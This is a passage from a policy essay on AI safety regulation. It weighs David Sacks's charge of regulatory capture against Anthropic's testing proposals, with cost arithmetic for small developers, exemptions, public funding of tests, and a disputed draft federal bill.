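David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can afford its fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that it would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now making.

The arithmetic partly supports him, because any fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of tests and audits cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, it would take about 0.02% of Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate revenue as of mid-2026, but 20% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million.

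Regulators could exempt small companies, but an exemption based on revenue alone would go too far. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and customise. An exemption based on tested ability would be safer, provided that the first round of tests was cheap. In its policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. That would help with Sacks's custom models, most of which are variations on a larger model and could rely on that model's assessment unless someone had trained them further in biology.

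Public funding would also help. If a government body ran and paid for the tests, the cost to a start-up would be mostly staff time. SecureBio's test of 52 models suggests that even a nonprofit can afford basic comparisons. Novice trials cost more, and under a presumption by comparison a small company might have to accept a finding because it could not afford to contest it. A shared trial of several companies' models would spread the cost and produce better evidence than each company could get alone.

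Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow.

Large companies could capture regulation by making it too weak as well as too expensive. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the bill's terms bad even for a compromise. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like in law.

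Amodei has since argued that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further. That would limit the damage if the industry weakened the federal law, but small companies would have more rules to follow. Sacks's complaint is a good argument for cheap first-round tests and public funding, but a weaker one against a common tester. The present system favours whichever company discloses least, whatever its size, because a company with no finding can compete against one that has published an honest finding.
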